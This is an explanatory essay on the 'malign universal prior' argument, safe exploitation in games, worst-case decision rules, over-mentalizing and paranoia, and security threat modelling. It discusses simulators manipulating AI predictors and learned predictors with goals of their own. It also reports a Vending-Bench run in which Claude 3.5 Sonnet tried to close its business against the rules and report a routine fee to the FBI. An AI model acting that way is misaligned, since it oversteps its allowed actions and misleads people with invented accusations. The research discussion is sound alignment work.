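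Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | y) its length if y is already available. The shortest programs for the real Predictoria and for one simulation then have these lengths:

Real: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start | laws) + K(pointer to the planet | …)

Simulated: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start | laws) + K(pointer to the simulation | …)

The first terms are identical, and the second may be close because Adversaria's life, computers and plans all develop from its starting conditions, so the program doesn't have to describe them. The pointer gives the location of the observations in the universe, and Dai takes the two pointers to be about equally long. Each simulation then has roughly the same weight as the real Predictoria, and together the simulations vastly outweigh it.

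The simulations might outweigh the real planet even if the second terms differ by a fairly large amount. If Adversaria's start takes 30 bits more to describe, each simulation has about a billionth of the real planet's weight, but a trillion of them together still outweigh it by more than 900 to one. However, this depends on the pointers. If the program has to specify which of the trillion simulations it means, that takes about 40 more bits, and all the simulations together then have only about a billionth of the real planet's weight. Extra copies therefore don't automatically add weight here, whereas they do under self-indication.

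Dai's argument also requires civilisations like Adversaria to be reasonably common among those that reach Predictoria's level. If they are, the passing of time may not reassure Predictoria. Once the simulators have interfered in one simulation, they can stop it and start another from an untouched copy that matches everything Predictoria has seen so far.

Wyeth adds a term for the moment when the simulators interfere. If they choose moments with short descriptions, such moments must become rare, because there are fewer than 2ᵏ descriptions shorter than k bits. For example, at most 1,023 moments have a description shorter than 10 bits. As moments pass without interference, Predictoria should learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But this could take many years, and its fear might return at every important decision.

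### Not expecting to run on a computer

Wyeth used to think that none of this amounted to an attack, because if the universal prior is the right way to form beliefs and it gives simulators a high probability, people should worry about simulators too. This is also a good reason to doubt that expecting interference is a weakness. If most agents in Predictoria's position really are in simulations, an agent that expects interference will do better on average than one that doesn't.

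He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction gives no special weight to hypotheses in which the predictor is part of the world it predicts. People know that whatever makes predictions about their universe is part of it, but under Solomonoff induction, observations might just as well come from inside a star or a dust cloud. A program for the real Predictoria therefore needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Adversaria's simulators care only about decision-makers, so a program that runs their world needs fewer bits to specify this. But it also needs bits to describe Adversaria, and Wyeth isn't sure that these outnumber the bits it avoids.

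A review of Xu's post illustrates the gap with a story about a being of godlike intelligence. Seven wizards summon it to save their world. It soon understands that world's laws, but the laws don't explain why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. The existence of simulators who wanted to influence such a being would explain that very well, so it decides to serve them. The reviewer concludes that any powerful agent is at risk if it favours simple explanations, can work out what simulators would want, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations.

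Wyeth still doubts the argument, which needs many conditions to hold. Adversaria must have a short description and produce intelligent life without having it written into the program, since a program that already contained a description of intelligence could use it to point at Predictoria's agent directly. Life must also appear fairly early, because a very late time may take many bits to specify. The civilisation must then care about influencing other mathematical universes, have enough computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and someone in it must be able to work out what Adversaria's civilisation wants. Wyeth compares the argument to a proof of God's existence that runs "I think, therefore God exists." He can't find an obvious logical flaw in it, but he guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice".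 That seems reasonable, since each condition lowers the probability and the argument gives no evidence that any real Adversaria meets them all.

### The argument without the prior

David Matolcsi (2024) claims in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the universal prior isn't essential. In his story, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent Oracle whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its demands for territory. The Oracle has to predict which choice the President will approve of ten years later. By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would be pleased.

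But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes little computation, so most Oracles in its position are probably simulated. It also concludes that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, so they would show a simulated Oracle a President who approves if it recommends surrender and disapproves if it recommends war. The Oracle therefore sincerely predicts that surrender will win approval, even though no simulator has contacted it.

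Matolcsi thinks Christiano's original argument has the same structure. Simulators gain influence in Matolcsi's version by running many simulations, while in Christiano's they can gain it by running even one, if their universe and the simulation's place in it have short descriptions. The prior becomes necessary in an infinite universe because there are infinitely many Oracles of both kinds, so counting them gives no answer.

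He blames the result mainly on asking for probabilities when the humans cared about expected value. Suppose the Oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, but a real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one. The real case contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, to the expected stakes, and the simulated case contributes about 1, so the Oracle should advise humanity as if the war were real. Unlike in Pascal's mugging, the large stakes here favour the ordinary hypothesis.

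However, this remedy requires the agent to know what matters. Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers aliens who build physical replicas of Earth, or "zoos", instead of simulations. Weighting Earths by their influence might help, but if the measure of influence is wrong, the aliens can exploit it by giving their zoos worthless territory that the measure counts as important. A commenter replied that an agent with the correct goals needs no separate measure. But if the agent learns its goals by watching a human teacher, the aliens can interfere with its predictions about the teacher.

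Calculating expected value also doesn't protect an agent that mainly cares about its own reward. A CDT agent that believes 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience will obey, much as Dr. Evil surrenders if he accepts Elga's indifference principle. Matolcsi thinks that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

### Can the simulators work out what to influence?

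Adversaria's inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate a world where anyone uses it exactly. They can only look for agents that use some approximation, and a practical approximation will probably favour programs that give answers quickly. A program that runs a whole universe until life evolves and then simulates other universes is extremely slow. The inhabitants may therefore have hardly any weight in the priors that people use, even if they have great weight in the universal prior, which nobody can use.

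The inhabitants also face a timing problem if they simulate an agent that might run their own program. Each nested simulation runs more slowly than the one containing it, so by the time the inhabitants see which of their actions the agent reads off, that action may be far in their past.

A natural reply is that the inhabitants don't need an exact simulation. They might reason in general terms about which worlds are common and what agents in them do, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom it will trust without building a copy of the government. Such reasoning could plausibly establish broad facts, such as that many agents want resources. It is less likely to predict the exact sequence of observations that a particular agent receives, which the inhabitants have to match for a long time before they can deceive the agent.

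Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe reflective oracles, which let machines that share an oracle make predictions about one another without contradiction. Programs can approximate at least one such oracle in the limit. But using a reflective oracle changes the prior, and nobody has used one to show that simulators could send a chosen message.

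An agent could also make itself harder to target. Xu suggests that it choose its universal machine based on very precise details of history. Simulators who couldn't reproduce that history without a lot of computation wouldn't know which version of the prior to aim for, and would lose the advantage of choosing targets that favour them.

### Time limits

One commenter on Wyeth's post prefers a computable version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs of a fixed length N that finish within T steps, and weights them equally. Short programs still count for more, because if a program needs only k of its N bits, the rest can take any value, so its copies make up 2⁻ᵏ of the total. A form of the theorem about losses also still holds relative to any predictor that fits within these limits.

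A strict time limit would probably exclude Adversaria, but it would also exclude a full simulation of our own universe. Another commenter argued that the search would then find some efficient prediction method whose inner workings nobody had chosen and which might have goals of its own. The first commenter didn't mind, since most of science outside particle physics also relies on efficient approximations. That is a fair defence of the method's accuracy, but it doesn't show the approximations will be harmless.

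The speed prior is a gentler alternative that penalises a program by the logarithm of its running time, so a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps loses only 100 bits. Taylor doubts this penalty would be enough, because a short, fast program could reason abstractly about the chance of being in a zoo without simulating any aliens. Xu mentions that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks, where the concern is what kind of predictor training will find.

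### One wrong prediction

The theorem about losses limits the prior's total loss, so the prior can't keep making mistakes. This doesn't rule out manipulation, because a manipulator may need only one mistake.

Suppose an honest program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and a program with scheming inhabitants has a weight of 2⁻⁹⁹⁰. As long as both predict correctly, the second keeps 1,024 times the weight of the first. When the inhabitants give a false prediction, the agent assigns the truth a probability of about 0.1% and loses about 10 bits. It then discards their program and relies on the honest one. The agent's total loss stays within the 1,000 bits that the theorem allows, but by then it may have surrendered territory or handed control to another AI.

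In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant defended such bounds as a reason to trust the time-limited method. Another then offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the bounds could exclude predictors with goals of their own. The bounds can't guarantee that the method is trustworthy unless each error does little harm and can be reversed.

### Setting one's own beliefs aside

A better decision theory might remove the simulators' incentive. Another commenter on Wyeth's post reasoned that simulators, like blackmailers, have no reason to target an agent that will predictably refuse to do what they want.

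The reply was that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and those beliefs come from the prior. To the agent, a malign hypothesis looks like part of its own model of the world, not a message from simulators. That model may predict that nearly every available action leads to disaster. The agent can't ignore the prediction just because its beliefs might be manipulated to harm it, since that suspicion is also a belief.

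The reply is right about an agent whose model gives it only predictions. If the agent can see that a prediction depends on simulators who are responding to its policy, it can refuse to cooperate, although simulators who can't foresee the refusal may still punish it. Matolcsi's Oracle can't refuse, because its job is to report the most likely observation, whatever makes it likely. Forbidding an agent to think about distant superintelligences is similarly difficult, because someone has to specify which programs to exclude.

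### What researchers have proved

The loss bound and Putnam's result are theorems, but the claim that scheming inhabitants would dominate the predictions rests on guesses about how easily life evolves, what civilisations want and how many bits it takes to specify an output channel. Most of the debate has taken place in forum posts, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten from 2018 to 2025.

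Wyeth and Hutter have proved results about the related problem of an agent that is part of the world it predicts. They start from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which chooses actions using a universal prior over environments but treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. Their variant, joint AIXI, uses a single universal prior to predict both its actions and its observations. In the simplest environment, each observation copies the agent's last action. An earlier theorem implies that for some sequences of actions, the prior never becomes permanently confident of this rule. However, when the prior is rescaled in the standard way so that its probabilities add to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic, computable environment, whatever the actions.

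In the negative result, an adversary chooses the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. The result confirms that a universal prior can fail when an agent applies it to its own behaviour, but the failure doesn't involve simulators.

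## Opponent models that are too specific, too hostile or too deep

An agent can be harmed by its model of an opponent who clearly exists, as well as by its model of one who may not, such as a simulator in a universal prior. This can happen when the model gives the real opponent a habit, motive or scheme that he doesn't have.

### Betting on a pattern

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who chooses each move at random with equal probability averages 0 whatever her opponent does, and this is the game's only equilibrium strategy. But suppose she believes that her opponent plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so always playing paper should gain her an average of 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.1 a round. If he switches to always playing scissors, she loses 1 a round, which is ten times the gain she expected.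 She should therefore play paper only if she thinks there is less than a 9% chance that he has switched.

She also needs a lot of evidence before she believes the pattern is real. Even over 200 rounds, a player who has a one-in-three chance of choosing rock each round has roughly a 3% chance of choosing it at least 40% of the time.

Worse, an opponent can display a pattern on purpose and then punish whoever responds to it. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) call this the "get-taught-and-exploited problem". In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock still averages 0 while his opponent studies him and plays each move with equal probability. When she switches to paper to exploit the pattern, he switches to scissors.

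Ganzfried and Sandholm's own poker program guards against drawing conclusions from too few hands, but not against this trick. It starts by assuming that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, and gives that assumption the weight of a set number of imaginary hands. Suppose an equilibrium player would raise half the time, and the program counts this as 20 hands. If the opponent raises in 3 of his first 10 real hands, the program estimates that he raises 13 times in 30, or 43% of the time. After 1,000 real hands with 300 raises, the estimate is 30.4%. The program then plays the best response to its estimates. In limit Texas hold'em, it won more than an approximate equilibrium strategy did against several opponents, including entrants in computer poker competitions. But a patient deceiver can play enough misleading hands to outweigh the imaginary ones.

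### Exploiting an opponent safely

A cautious player might decide to risk only what she has already won. Ganzfried and Sandholm imagine a player who is $50 ahead after 50 of 100 rounds and then adopts a strategy that could lose at most $1 a round on average. But she may have won the $50 by luck from an opponent who made no mistakes, and if she takes such risks whenever she is lucky, she can lose money on average. They concluded that a player cannot depart from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee the average that equilibrium play would bring.

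The same two researchers later disproved this, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) report in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) solves the problem by counting the opponent's mistakes instead of the player's winnings. A mistake is a "gift" if it would lower his average payoff against an equilibrium strategy. The player keeps a running total of gifts, assuming that the opponent played as well as is consistent with what she saw. She departs from equilibrium only when the total covers the most she could lose by doing so.

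An opponent can't give a gift in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, because every move does equally well against a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Suppose there is a fourth move, pencil, which loses to the other three. An opponent who plays pencil against that same strategy gives away 1 point. The player can then safely spend one round always playing paper, because even if he answers with scissors, she still averages at least 0 over the two rounds. She can't safely take the same risk after winning a round only because her rock happened to meet his scissors.

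This method requires an exact equilibrium, which nobody can calculate for the largest games, such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the equilibrium average with a lower floor, the worst result that the agent's existing strategy could bring. The agent can then exploit opponents without risking a worse result than that.

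A player who is willing to accept some risk can still choose how to take it. Here are four ways to play against the supposed 40/30/30 opponent:

| Strategy | Average if the model is right | Average against the worst reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.1 | −1 |
| Paper in every third round, equal thirds otherwise | 0.033 | −0.33 |
| Rock one third of the time, paper two thirds | 0.067 | −0.33 |

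The last strategy gains twice as much as the third for the same risk, because the rock she keeps protects her against scissors.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) applies a similar idea to small games such as Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. The program acts on an opponent's habit only when the confidence interval for its frequency lies well clear of the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. It works out a strategy against an opponent who partly follows this model and otherwise plays freely. Before using the strategy, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds a set limit. The calculation doesn't use the model, so an error in the model can reduce the program's gains but can't make it accept a strategy that exceeds the limit.

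Against one opponent that deviated from equilibrium in many small ways, a half-weighted response of this kind captured 46% of the possible gain at 6% of the risk. Across 24 scripted opponents, Li and Huang's program gained 6.2 times as much as a rival program that waited for firm proof before departing from equilibrium. Another rival used the same model but mixed full exploitation with equilibrium play, as in the third row of the table, and risked losing 13.6 times the budget. Li and Huang's program stayed within budget in all 36,000 hands they audited across three games.

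These are good results for a player who can calculate the worst case exactly, which is possible only in small games. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the program had confirmed any habit. A teacher can still win something from the program, but no more than the budget allows.

### Planning for the worst

Preparing for an opponent's most harmful reply makes sense in zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors and two-player poker, where one player's loss is the other's gain. In other games, that reply might also hurt the opponent. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) criticises maximin, the rule of always preparing for the most harmful reply, because it assumes that opponents want to do harm even against their own interests. A driver who followed maximin would never leave home, since another driver could always ram her. The paper compromises by assuming that an opponent does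 his worst with some small probability and otherwise pursues his own interests. If the driver values a trip at 10 and a crash at −10,000, she should set out as long as she thinks the probability of meeting a homicidal driver is below about 0.1%.

Hostile assumptions do even more harm when both sides make them. In Myerson's game, when both players prepare for the worst, both act aggressively, and each gets less than half of what they would have got if both had been friendly.

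In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the standard form of a milder rule, called maxmin expected utility. Their agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For each act, the agent finds the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives, and it chooses the act for which this minimum is highest.

Suppose a farmer can plant wheat, which earns $50 an acre in any weather, or maize, which earns $100 in a wet year and $20 in a dry one. She thinks the chance of a wet year is somewhere between 30% and 80%, but can't narrow it further. If she plans for the worst case, 30%, she expects maize to earn $44 on average, so she plants wheat. If the true chance is 60%, maize would have earned $68 on average, and her caution costs her an average of $18 an acre. She is choosing as if an adversary would set the chance of a wet year after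 seeing what she had planted. The security writer Bruce Schneier has criticised a similar habit in public policy.

In return, the farmer is guaranteed to earn, on average, at least as much as she counted on, provided the true chance lies within her range. If she had assumed the midpoint of 55%, she would have planted maize expecting $64 and might have got $44. The guarantee matters more to a farmer who would lose her land if she earned $44 than to one with savings.

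Another argument for the rule is that many people already behave this way. They would rather bet on an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls than on an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. No single estimate of the unknown mixture can explain both preferences, but a range of estimates can. This is good evidence of how people choose, though it doesn't prove that their caution is wise.

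### Infra-Bayesianism

The best reason for planning for the worst applies to agents that can't describe the world they live in. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, explained it in an interview on the podcast AXRP. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over hypotheses that it can compute. The real world is usually more complicated than any of them, particularly if it contains other agents as clever as this one. The agent is therefore certain that one of its hypotheses is true when none of them is, and the usual theorems about learning from evidence no longer apply.

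Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that describes part of the world and leaves the rest open. Suppose the world is an endless string of 0s and 1s, and the agent suspects that every second digit is 0. Its hypothesis contains every distribution in which that is true, whatever the other digits are. The agent plans as if an adversary chose those other digits, because averaging over the set would amount to predicting them, and they may follow no rule the agent could compute.

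The agent still learns, because it has a prior over these sets and shifts its belief towards the ones that predict well. To value an act, it takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages across hypotheses. Suppose the farmer gives equal weight to her vague hypothesis of 30% to 80% and to a precise one of 60%. Maize is then worth half of $44 plus half of $68, or $56, so she plants it. Her pessimism applies only to what her hypotheses leave open, so she loses less by it as precise hypotheses predict well and gain weight.

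Planning for the worst also gives a solution to Newcomb's problem. The agent lets an imagined adversary choose any prediction, rather than trying to simulate the predictor, and assumes that a false prediction would give the agent infinite utility. The adversary wants the worst outcome for the agent, so it never chooses a false prediction. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes one. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite utility with a more natural rule that false predictions are impossible.

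The solution fails in one version where the agent can see inside the box. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, the agent never sees it full and so can't prove the prediction false. The adversary can therefore leave the box empty. The solution works if the predictor instead predicts what the agent would do on seeing the box empty, because the agent can then prove a wrong prediction false by taking the empty box alone.

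Kosoy notes that in zero-sum games, an infra-Bayesian agent does as well as possible almost by definition, since it already expects an adversary. She hopes to prove something similar for other games, where the agent would have to prepare only for moves that a sensible opponent might make. It could then ignore the possibility of a driver who rams people at the cost of his own life. At the time of the interview, she believed the result was provable but hadn't worked it out.

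Infra-Bayesianism is a good argument for pessimism about things an agent can't model, but a weaker one for pessimism about the weather or a neighbour, where ordinary records would narrow the range of possibilities. An agent that leaves its hypotheses vaguer than it has to will do worse because it guards against an adversary it could have ruled out.

### One level too many

An agent can also go wrong by treating an opponent as cleverer than he is. Suppose you wave to a friend in the street and he doesn't wave back. He may not have seen you, he may have ignored you, or he may have followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain depth of mentalizing, the number of levels of "she thinks that I think" an agent uses to model another. Each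 explanation gives the friend more elaborate thoughts about you than the one before. If he hadn't seen you, the second and third explanations are over-mentalizing.

They tested the idea with computer agents that played an ultimatum game for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Every agent except the deepest has a counterpart one level above it that can predict its reasoning:

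| Depth | Role | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Sender | Makes random offers, or starts near zero and raises its offer after each refusal |
| 0 | Receiver | Works out which of these simple senders it faces |
| 1 | Sender | Predicts what the depth-0 receiver will conclude, and misleads it |
| 2 | Receiver | Expects a sender that is trying to mislead it |

Every agent except the random sender also had a minimum share that it wanted, either 0.1 or 0.5 for senders and 0 or 0.35 for receivers. Alon and colleagues ran each pairing 20 times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

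Depth helped an agent when its opponent was exactly one level below it. The depth-0 receiver could usually tell from the first offer whether a simple sender was random. It refused a non-random sender until the offers rose, but accepted anything above its minimum from a random one, since refusing would have changed nothing.

The depth-1 sender convinced the receiver that it was random by opening with an offer of 0.1 to 0.4, which a simple bargaining sender would hardly ever make. It then cut its offers to the minimum, and the receiver kept accepting them. The depth-2 receiver recognised this trick and refused low offers, as if it had a higher minimum, which made the more demanding kind of sender improve its offers.

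But the depth-2 receiver did badly against simple senders. It knew that a strategic sender might pretend to be random, so it needed about five rounds on average to recognise a sender that really was random, compared with two for the depth-0 receiver. It lost little from this delay, but much more against a simple sender that would have raised its offers if refused. The receiver's model included only strategic and random senders. Offers near zero seemed unlike those of a strategic sender pretending to be random, so the receiver concluded that they were random and accepted most of them. Since only a refusal would have made the sender offer more, the offers stayed low and the receiver never saw any evidence against its belief.

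The loss can be large. Suppose a game lasts 12 rounds and the sender's offers reach 0.5 units after six refusals. A receiver that refuses six times and accepts the remaining six offers gets 3 units, while one that accepts 0.1 units in every round gets 1.2.

Alon and colleagues present these results as a possible mechanism for paranoia, but the most harmful error in their simulations looks more like resignation. The receiver accepted bad offers because it thought nobody was responding to it. Suspicion contributed only indirectly, because the receiver was designed to expect trickery and its model left out simple bargainers. The simulations are therefore better evidence against leaving out simple opponents than against thinking deeply. Alon and colleagues suggest that a receiver could reason at depth 2 and still include every shallower kind of sender, though this would take more computation.

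### When behaviour is noisy

In the main simulations, the agents nearly always chose the option they rated highest, so a strange offer was unlikely to be accidental. When Alon and colleagues ran the game with much noisier choices, the depth-0 receiver struggled to identify any sender.

The depth-2 receiver made a different mistake. It took a random sender for a strategic but fairly generous one that kept making errors, so it did not believe that the randomness was a trick. Alon and colleagues conclude that false suspicion requires both ambiguous behaviour and a belief that the behaviour is deliberate. This is plausible and fits the example of the friend who doesn't wave. They also claim that the two conditions are sufficient, but two levels of noise in one game are limited evidence for that.

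### Noticing that no model fits

A companion study by several of the same researchers, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), gives shallow agents a way to detect that something is wrong when they face deeper agents, even if they can't identify what it is. A depth-0 receiver can't model a depth-1 sender, but it can detect that its partner's behaviour doesn't match anything it can model.

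The receiver makes two checks for each kind of sender in its model. First, it compares the sequence of offers with those such a sender would typically make. A sender that is pretending to be random tends to repeat the same low offer, which the receiver can detect because a repetitive sequence compresses more easily than a random one. Second, the receiver checks whether it has earned about as much as it should have. If no kind of sender in the model passes both checks, the receiver refuses every offer for the rest of the game.

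This hurts both sides, but a depth-1 sender can foresee it and so has a reason to behave better. Without the checks, the deceptive sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected. The checks forced it to vary its offers and make some of them larger. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender still cheated as far as the checks allowed, because it could predict exactly when they would detect it.

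The strictness of the checks matters a lot. Strict settings often flagged a sender that really was random, and the receiver then lost money by refusing its offers. Against a deceptive sender, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half. The best settings varied from sender to sender. Alon and colleagues observe that an oversensitive detector could make an agent look paranoid even when it isn't over-mentalizing.

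Such checks might also alert an over-mentalizing receiver, because a long run of nearly identical low offers doesn't look random. The receiver would then do better to refuse a few offers and see how the sender responds than to refuse every offer from then on. A simple bargaining sender would raise its offer after each refusal, but a receiver that refused everything would never benefit.

### Evidence from people

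Mild suspicion is common. In a survey of more than 7,000 people, nearly 20% had felt at times in the past year that others were against them, and about 8% that people had acted deliberately to harm them. Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020) cite the survey in *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* and propose that such beliefs may come from a general difficulty with learning in uncertain conditions, which need not involve thinking about other people.

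Participants chose repeatedly among three decks of cards. Each choice won 100 points or lost 50, and in the original version the best deck won 90% of the time at first. Once a participant had picked the best deck in nine out of ten consecutive turns, the decks changed places without warning. Participants therefore had to judge whether a loss was bad luck or a sign that the decks had changed. The game involved no other people who could have been plotting against them.

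In the laboratory, 11 people with high paranoia scores got through 2.5 changes of deck on average, compared with 4.8 for 21 people with low scores. Reed and colleagues then tested 307 people online, and those with high scores again got through fewer changes and earned fewer points. They were also more likely to abandon a deck that had just won, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they stayed with a deck after a loss. In a statistical model of their choices, the more paranoid participants appeared to start with a stronger expectation that the decks would change. Rats given repeated doses of methamphetamine, which can cause paranoia in people, showed a similar pattern when they searched three holes for sugar.

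The results for people are fairly weak correlations. Paranoia accounted for only about 2% to 3% of the variation in how often online participants abandoned a winning deck, and more than half of those who started the online study dropped out. The more paranoid participants were also more anxious and depressed, and in the laboratory study 82% of them took psychiatric medication, compared with 24% of the others. The rat experiments provide better evidence about cause because the experimenters controlled the drug, but rats can't report whether they think others mean them harm.

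Still, over-mentalizing can't easily explain why paranoid people struggle with a card task. The two accounts also describe different mistakes. The depth-2 receiver settles on a belief and stops testing it, while Reed and colleagues' paranoid participants changed their minds too readily. Both accounts could be true of the same person, who might expect the world to keep changing and explain each change as somebody's plan.

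Alon and colleagues have proposed an experiment that could help separate the accounts. People would play at least 12 rounds of the ultimatum game against computer partners that reason at different depths. If over-mentalizing is the cause, people with high paranoia scores should do badly against simple partners but as well as anyone else against deceptive ones. If a general difficulty with learning is the cause, they should probably struggle against both. Until someone runs this kind of experiment, Reed and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they tested people, while Alon and colleagues tested only programs.

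### A vending machine and the FBI

AI agents can invent wrongdoing too. For their 2025 benchmark Vending-Bench, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending-machine business for long periods. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine because it wrongly assumed its orders had already arrived. It then decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the simulation kept charging the usual $2 daily fee, the model treated the charge as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

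One run can't show how often agents do this, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, but the run shows how an ordinary mistake can lead to a hostile explanation. A charge on a closed business would be suspicious, so a detector like Alon and colleagues' might have flagged it too. The model needed to check whether its business had closed.

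## Threat modelling and paranoia in security practice

People who protect computer systems have to imagine attackers before any appear, because it is too late to protect a file once a thief has copied it. They usually do this by threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong, who might cause it and what to do about it. In this field, a "threat" is anything that might go wrong, so the word covers careless colleagues as well as blackmailers like Alice.

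### The four questions

Many practitioners organise threat modelling around four questions, which *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains. Suppose a dental practice is adding online booking to its website. To answer "What are we working on?", the staff might sketch how a booking travels from a patient's phone to the appointment diary, and mark what is worth protecting, such as medical records. To answer "What can go wrong?", they might list possible attackers and what each could do. A thief might guess the receptionist's password, a former employee might still know it, and a prankster might fill the diary with invented patients.

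The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack words it broadly because a team can fix a problem, remove the risk, pass it to someone else or accept it. The practice could demand a second proof of identity from staff, stop storing copies of patients' passports, insure itself against theft and accept the risk of an occasional prankster. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers whether the work made the system safer and whether it was worth the time.

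Threat modelling is useful mainly because early changes are easy. The practice can drop the passport copies from its plan in a minute, but removing them from a finished system might take weeks. Threat modelling also helps a team set priorities. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project* says it usually produces a prioritised list of improvements, and Schneier's *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* says experts use it to avoid irrelevant risks and excessive costs. These claims rest more on practitioners' experience than on measurement, and Shostack sells training in the method.

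MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, gives a good argument for imagining attackers and not just accidents. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Even at a billion random inputs a second, the program would almost certainly not receive one before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to work one out. A defender who judged the danger by how often the program fails by chance would conclude that it was safe.

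### Movie-plot threats

Schneier calls dangers "movie-plot threats" when they get attention because they would make a good film. At a conference in 2010, a moderator asked a panel of experts for their nightmare scenarios. The answers included attacks on the power grid and the financial system, while Schneier said his own nightmare was that "people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios".

A vivid danger can displace a likely one because both compete for the same money. Suppose the dental practice has a one in five chance each year of losing $50,000 to a fraudulent email, and one chance in 10,000 of losing $1 million to foreign spies. It has $2,000 to spend, which is enough to halve either risk. That money would save an average of $5,000 a year if spent on preventing fraud, but only $50 a year if spent on keeping out spies.

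In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) criticises people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. They count the possible harm of an action but not its benefits, and they expect its supporters to prove that disaster is impossible. They also base their case on what nobody knows, which lets them imagine many possible harms. The same reasoning can support either side of a dispute. When volcanic ash from Iceland spread over Europe, planes might have crashed if they had flown, but grounding them might have meant that patients died waiting for transplant organs.

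That last objection resembles the attempt to cancel Pascal's mugger with an opposite mugger, and has the same limitation, since two disasters are seldom equally likely. Schneier recommends estimating the probabilities. This is good advice for email fraud, which happens often enough to measure, but less helpful for a new kind of attack. Preparing for the worst, as in the maxmin rule, can still make sense for someone who could not survive the loss. Schneier also wants anyone who proposes a change to justify it against the status quo. That rule also puts the burden of proof on one side, and it would protect a bad security measure already in place.

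The computer scientist James Mickens made fun of his security colleagues in *This World of Ours* (2014). In a passage that Schneier reprinted in *Mickens on Security* (2015), he compared the threat models in their papers to a telenovela script, full of conspiracies and villains with fantastic powers. In reality, he wrote, "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad". He argued that a good password and some care with email will probably be enough unless your enemy is Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, in which case nothing you do will help.

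Mickens is right that most people gain little by planning against an intelligence agency. But his two categories leave out many real attackers, such as a criminal gang that specialises in dental practices or a violent former partner who knows the answers to the victim's security questions. The joke also implies that defence against a powerful agency is hopeless, but a modest defence can make spying on everybody too expensive, even if it can't protect one person whom the agency badly wants to watch.

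Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, listed bad habits in threat modelling in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* One is "admiration for the problem", or analysing a danger at length without looking for a practical solution. Another is losing sight of the whole system by focusing too much on particular adversaries, assets or techniques. They also warned against searching for one perfect diagram of the system and leaving the work to a "hero" with a supposedly unique mind. Relying on a hero is particularly risky with movie-plot threats, because nobody else feels qualified to call them silly.

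### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a security professional called Coral distinguishes "ordinary paranoia" from the "security mindset", a term she takes from Schneier. Ordinary paranoia is the skill of imagining what an attacker might do and blocking it. The security mindset also requires looking for mistakes in the defender's own assumptions.

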